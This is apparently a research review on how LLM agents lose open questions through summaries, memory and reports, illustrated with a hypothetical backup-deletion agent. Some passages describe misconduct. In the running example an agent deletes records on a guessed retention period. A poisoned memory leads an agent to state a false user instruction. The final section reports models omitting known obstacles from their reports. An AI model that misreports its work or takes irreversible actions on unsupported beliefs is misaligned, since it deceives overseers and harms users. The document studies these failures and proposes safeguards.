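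A model might also state one belief and act on another. If the backup agent reports a 5% chance that the backup is the only copy and then deletes it without a scan, either it didn't act on that belief or it badly misjudged the stakes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes asking for a probability and a decision together, in tasks where the best decision depends on the probability, and checking whether any nearly rational agent could have given both. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models' stated beliefs agreed well with their choices in searches for promising molecules.

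### Who supplies the possible answers?

A belief state needs a set of possibilities. In Kumar and colleagues' version of ALFWorld, the software has a complete list of containers, and the belief has no category for "somewhere else" because the game never hides an object outside them. Suppose the backup agent gave server A a probability of 0.6 and server B 0.4 for holding the second copy. If it found nothing on either, there would be no probability left to scale up. If it had started with 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for "somewhere else", the probability of "somewhere else" would rise to 1, indicating that the agent needed to consider new places.

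*Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to plan for a simulated kitchen robot that receives vague instructions such as "prepare the kitchen for a party". The model proposes several sets of objects the person might want, where the objects in each set should go, and where each hidden object might be now. Each complete combination becomes one hypothesis, with a weight based on the model's confidence in its parts.

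After each action, a filter removes the hypotheses that contradict what the robot sees. If the total weight $w$ of the remaining ones falls below 0.3, the language model reads the history and proposes more:

$$b' = b_{\text{old}} + (1 - w)\,b_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose the hypotheses that put the second copy on server A have a total weight of 0.8, and a scan of server A finds nothing. An ordinary Bayesian update would raise the total weight of the other hypotheses from 0.2 to 1. This method leaves them at 0.2 and divides the 0.8 among the new proposals. That leaves room for possibilities nobody had listed, but the 0.8 is the weight of the hypotheses the scan ruled out, not an estimate of how likely an unlisted possibility was.

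A conventional POMDP planner then chooses the robot's next action. On 300 tasks, this system clearly outperformed agents in which GPT-4.1 chose the actions itself. Planning from only the most likely hypothesis was much worse. Asking for all the hypotheses in a single flat list was worse still, which Tang and colleagues attribute to invented details. The success rate was lowest when the language model was given the hypotheses and chose the action itself. This result is a concern for designs such as the Belief-State Engine, which rely on a language model to act well on a good belief, although GPT-4.1 is now an old model.

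The filter can recover from a missing hypothesis only if an observation contradicts most of the existing ones. If the language model's hypotheses don't include an engineer's laptop, and the scan finds a plausible copy on server A, nothing triggers a search for new hypotheses. Still, competing hypotheses should help an agent prioritise its questions, as Liu suggested for SLEUTH.

### Beyond text games

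Text games are convenient for these experiments because the true state is known, observations are clear and mistakes do little harm. The backup agent has none of these advantages. Results may not carry over well even from one text game to another. *Agent-BRACE* completed only 30.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 27.9% for the trained agent without a belief.

*Beyond Memory* provides the best evidence from other kinds of task. Its agent, PoS, writes a belief that includes the state of the world, the goal, what it still needs to learn and what it still needs to do. It chooses one of these gaps to work on at a time. A separate call to the same language model checks each update for contradictions and unsupported claims, and the software changes the agent's instructions if it stops making progress. The tests covered ALFWorld, LOCA-Bench (tasks with long descriptions of the environment), faults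 in computer systems and medical diagnosis. These are the success rates for two of the three language models:

| Task | Qwen3.7-Plus, full log | Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS | GLM-5.3, full log | GLM-5.3, PoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7% | 88.8% | 93.3% | 97.0% |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6% | 56.4% | 62.9% | 70.9% |
| Computer faults | 24.3% | 38.8% | 32.0% | 49.5% |
| Medical diagnosis | 38.9% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 52.2% |

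On ALFWorld, the gain shrank from 26 points to 4 with the stronger model, which fits what Kumar and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet. On computer faults, the gain was at least as large with the stronger model. This suggests that results from text games may understate how much an explicit belief helps a capable model on harder problems. Finding a fault is also fairly close to the backup agent's work, because both require choosing which evidence to collect before committing to an answer.

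The extra accuracy required more tokens. On computer faults, PoS with Qwen3.7-Plus used five times as many as the agent that read its full log, mostly to write and check the belief. The checks seem to be essential for some tasks. Without them, PoS with Qwen3.7-Plus scored 44.6% on LOCA-Bench, barely more than the full-log agent and eight points below the best competing method. No version removed only the list of things the agent still needed to learn, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from that list.

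## How open questions are lost during long tasks

An agent can record an open question correctly at the start of a task and still lose it later. On a long task, what the agent knows passes from a conversation into a summary, then into a memory for later sessions, and finally into a report. An unknown can turn into a fact or disappear at any of these points. Suppose the backup agent has asked how long the company must keep its customer records, and the employee hasn't replied:

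| Where the question is | What the text contains | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open-question record | Retention period unknown; ask before deleting | Nothing |
| Conversation | "I'll use three years for now" | The other possible answers |
| Summary | Retention period: three years | The fact that the agent chose the number |
| Memory | Customer records expire after three years | The task and date the number came from |
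| Final report | Deleted one expired backup, freed 40 GB | The question itself |

Each change is small, and someone skimming the text might not object to any of them. But the backup is five years old and the real retention period is seven, so the agent has illegally deleted records because it guessed the retention period.

### Early assumptions in conversation

People often give a language model part of a request and add the rest as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated such conversations with 15 models and six kinds of task. The models received either complete instructions in a single message or an incomplete request with details added over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in the multi-turn conversations, according to the paper's abstract (a figure caption gives 35%). The models' aptitude fell somewhat and their reliability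 fell much more, so the same model could do a task well in one conversation and badly in the next.

Laban and Hayashi conclude that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". More specifically, according to He and colleagues, who built the conversation checker with a queue for questions, the models failed to revise incorrect assumptions even when later turns contradicted them. Suppose the backup agent has drafted a deletion plan based on a three-year retention period, and six messages later the employee mentions that the backup includes tax records. The agent should reopen the retention question, but it already has a finished plan that depends on the old answer.

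He and colleagues also cite a study of real conversations by Shaikh and colleagues, in which language models started a clarification only a third as often as the people they were talking to. Early misunderstandings in those conversations predicted later breakdowns.

The 15 models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may be different now. The cause is also disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it, not to a lack of ability. Their method for closing this gap significantly reduced the drop across a range of models. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a model that guesses what the user wants will be right in some conversations and wrong in others, which looks like unreliability.

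Since the models did much better when they received everything in one message, a harness could collect the employee's answers and restart the task from a single complete request. It would have to copy the open questions too, because if it copied only the latest plan, the new conversation would begin with "three years" as an instruction.

### When an observation doesn't change the belief

An agent can also fail by neglecting evidence it has already observed. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees a knife on a table and then goes to look for a knife. It reports that such neglect was a predominant cause of failure in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks.

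To find out what the agents believed, Wang and colleagues added a yes/no question to the agent's history $h$, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and compared the scores $\ell$ that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

$$\beta(h,q) = \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h,q)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing,q)\big]$$

The second bracket is the same comparison with an empty history. Subtracting it removes any general tendency to answer "yes" to that question. A positive $\beta$ means the agent leans towards "yes".

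Wang and colleagues applied this to 100 cases in which a trained agent had ignored an observation. Before acting, the agents had no strong belief either way. After acting, but before seeing the result, they strongly believed something false. The observation then moved the belief slightly in the right direction but left it wrong, which the researchers call *belief inertia*. The belief that persisted was therefore a new one, formed when the agents assumed what their action would do.

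Suppose the backup agent checks the company's retention schedule, expecting to find three years for customer records, but finds no entry for them. An agent with belief inertia would carry on as though it had read "three years". It would treat the question as closed, and the log would show a lookup that appeared to support the answer.

When Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state to the agents' history, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed many more tasks. This suggests that the agents could have succeeded if they had updated their beliefs, although the description may also have included facts the agents had not yet observed.

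Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write three things after each action: what it expected to happen, whether the observation agrees, and a revised belief. For the lookup, the agent would write that it expected a number of years, that it found no entry, and that the retention period is still unknown. These are the success rates on tasks that the agents had not seen in training:

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
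|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted with ReAct | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on examples | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The small models gained a lot from training with the method, but DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that only received new instructions, gained at most about three points when it already used ReAct. With a prompt that left out the reasoning, it started from lower scores and gained five to six points on these tasks. The 100 cases came from trained agents, so they are weak evidence about how often a frontier model ignores its observations. Oddly, according to the paper's formulas, the model already has the observation when it writes down what it expected, so it could adjust the expectation to match. Asking for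 the prediction before running the action would prevent this.

### What a summary keeps

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness often has the model summarise the older part of the log and then removes the original. The summary has to leave most things out, and a single word like "unconfirmed" is easy to drop. Without that word, the agent can't tell from its context that "three years" was a guess.

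*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how this can happen even to a claim that nobody in the conversation proposed. An agent reads, in a document from an untrusted source, that the user prefers to make data public. A language model later condenses the session into a profile of the user and includes the preference. In another session, the agent retrieves the profile and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." The example is hypothetical, but agents with memory routinely do each step.

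*Omni-Decision* and *Agent-BRACE* report that agents did worse with a prose summary than with a structured record. But their tests measured how often the agents succeeded, so they don't show whether the summaries dropped open questions, turned them into facts, or failed in some other way. A more direct test would put a known number of open questions into a log, have a model summarise it, and count how many the summary keeps open, how many it states as facts and how many it omits.

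A harness can avoid much of the risk by storing the open-question records outside the conversation and copying them word for word into the context after each summary. The summary could still contain "Retention period: three years", which would leave the agent with two conflicting entries. The agent might follow either, so the harness should also block the deletion while the record is open.

### Memory with several candidate answers

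A memory that lasts between sessions can preserve a mistake for much longer. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls an online service several times and gets no reply. The agent stores "the service failed" and avoids the service from then on. The real cause may have been a temporary limit on the number of calls, but the agent never finds out because it never tries again. Liao and colleagues call this a *self-reinforcing error*.

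Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions with a number for each, e.g. one for "the service is down" and another for "the service is limiting calls". When the agent retrieves the memory, it sees all of them. If a new observation supports a candidate with strength $\Delta$, its number $p$ rises to

$$p' = \min\big(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

If an observation supports a competing candidate instead, $p$ drops to 0.25 and the system archives the old value.

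Suppose the backup agent finds a note that gives the retention period as three years, and stores this with $p = 0.7$. It then finds two more files with the same figure, each with a strength of 0.7, and the probability rises to 0.91 and then to 0.97. That would be reasonable if the files were independent, but if both copy the note, the agent has learned nothing new. When an email from the legal department mentions seven years, "three years" falls to 0.25 and "seven years" enters the memory. The agent recovers quickly, but a mistaken email would lower the probability of a correct entry just as quickly.

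Liao and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld and LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations of up to 35 sessions. The LoCoMo score measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference answer.

| Memory | LoCoMo score (GPT-4o) | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4% |
| Mem0 | 39.7 | 39.8% |
| ReadAgent | 10.0 | 54.0% |
| BeliefMem | 42.9 | 58.7% |
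| BeliefMem with half of the stored experience | – | 59.9% |

BeliefMem had the best average score on both tests, but only by a modest margin. When using all its stored experience, it scored slightly below ReadAgent on ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

Other tests address uncertainty more directly. Hiding the candidates' numbers from the agent reduced the share of ALFWorld tasks it completed from 59.9% to 51.8%. Storing only one conclusion for each item reduced it to 28.7%, but that comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of storing several, because Mem0 and ReadAgent also store single conclusions and did much better than 28.7%. When Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions in the memory, BeliefMem corrected them almost twice as often as a memory with single conclusions, and took 4.75 steps on average.

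BeliefMem keeps rival answers visible, but it is less suited to questions that have no answer yet. It stores a candidate only if an observation supports it, so "retention period unknown" would have no entry. It also gives every new candidate a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, so a hunch that deserves 0.3 is stored at 0.7. When the agent searches its memory, entries that haven't been updated recently rank lower. In the ALFWorld settings, each time step without an update divides an entry's ranking score by ten. An open question that is waiting for the employee's reply doesn't change for days, so in a large memory it would rank too low for the agent to find.

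The numbers are also uncalibrated confidence scores, according to the paper's appendix, so an agent shouldn't use them directly as probabilities in a value-of-information calculation. The cap of 0.99 happens to offer some protection. With the payoffs used earlier for the backup, even a 1% chance that it is the only copy makes deleting it immediately slightly worse than leaving it alone, so an agent that took the scores literally would never delete it based on memory alone.

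### Recording what supports a claim

He and Yu's proposal, from September 2026, is to store each claim with a label for the kind of thing it is and links to whatever it came from. For the retention period, the labels could work like this:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Observed event | The agent opened the retention schedule and found no entry |
| Attributed report | The employee wrote "seven years" |
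| Interpretation of memory | The employee seems to want old backups kept |
| Hypothesis | Companies usually keep such records for three years |

A claim that depends on a hypothesis or any other unverified material can't become an observed event or an attributed report. "Three years" would therefore remain a hypothesis no matter how many times it was summarized. A signed message from the employee counts as a report of what she said, not as an observation that her statement is true.

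The links also deal with the problem of copied files. Two claims count as independent only if they trace back to separate sources. If $R_u$ and $R_v$ are the sets of accepted original sources for claims $u$ and $v$, the condition is

$$R_u \neq \varnothing, \quad R_v \neq \varnothing, \quad R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing$$

Three files that all copied the same note would fail this test, provided that the system knew about the copying.

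Before the agent makes a statement about itself, its user or their dealings, a program checks that stored claims support the statement, that those claims are still current, and that the recipient may see them. If the agent were about to write "You approved a three-year retention period", the program would find no such report from the employee and would block or reword the sentence. A statement about a server's contents may fall outside these categories and so go unchecked.

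He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19, the agent was about to make a statement it shouldn't. Their program let none of these through unqualified and allowed all five well-supported statements. A simpler rule that used only source tags released 18 of the 19, and a rule that made no such distinctions released all 19. This shows that the program follows its own rules on the cases its designers thought of. The test used no language model, and the cases were already in a structured form. In a real system, software would have to extract the claims from ordinary text and recognise that "three years" came from the model's general knowledge, and a mistake there would label a guess as a report.

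He and colleagues' conversation checker has gone through more testing. It records what each claim depends on and whether the claim still stands. If the employee corrects the retention period, the checker follows the links and flags "the backup has expired" and "delete the backup", but not "another copy exists". He and colleagues wrote a conversation to demonstrate this, in which a team chooses software based on three assumptions, one of them unconfirmed. When that assumption turns out to be wrong, the checker has to flag the choice of software without affecting an unrelated decision about access. They prove that the checker finds every claim with a recorded link to the withdrawn one, but it can't find a dependency that the language model failed to record.

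In one of their tests, a model reads a long stream of facts and must report the current values. Later facts replace 35% to 40% of the facts in the stream, and an ordinary search can return old and new versions together. On questions that need one fact, accuracy was between 46% and 95% without the checker, depending on the model, and between 94% and 98% with it. This is good evidence that tracking which facts are still current helps when facts change. But every question in the test had a current answer, so the result doesn't show how well the checker preserves questions that don't have one.

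### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent must tell someone about any question still open at the end of a task. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, do this less reliably than their predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for the hardest projects and Sol as one for everyday work.

According to the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles" when they reported their work. The card has a section titled "Blocker Deception". The earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests named "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" under deceptive interactions with users.

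An agent can't report an obstacle that its summary has dropped, and a better summary would help with that. But better memory won't help if the agent still has the obstacle in its context and leaves it out of its report. The overview's use of the word "known" suggests the second problem. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the omissions amount to deception, because a model that has learned to write short, confident reports might leave out the same things.

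He and Yu's check on statements wouldn't catch such a report. "Deleted one backup and freed 40 GB" may be accurate in every word and still omit that nobody confirmed the retention period. To find an omission, a program needs a list of what the report should contain, and the open-question records are such a list. The harness can print them at the end of the report without asking the model to remember them:

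```
Done:      cleared temporary files, 12 GB freed
Not done:  delete the old backup
Open:      retention period (asked the employee on Monday, no reply)
Assumed:   none recorded
```

This works only for obstacles that have a record. The harness can create some of those records itself, because it runs the tools and receives their error messages. If the agent tries to open the retention policy and the file is missing, the harness can immediately add "retention policy not found" to the list and keep it there until a later attempt succeeds or a person dismisses it.
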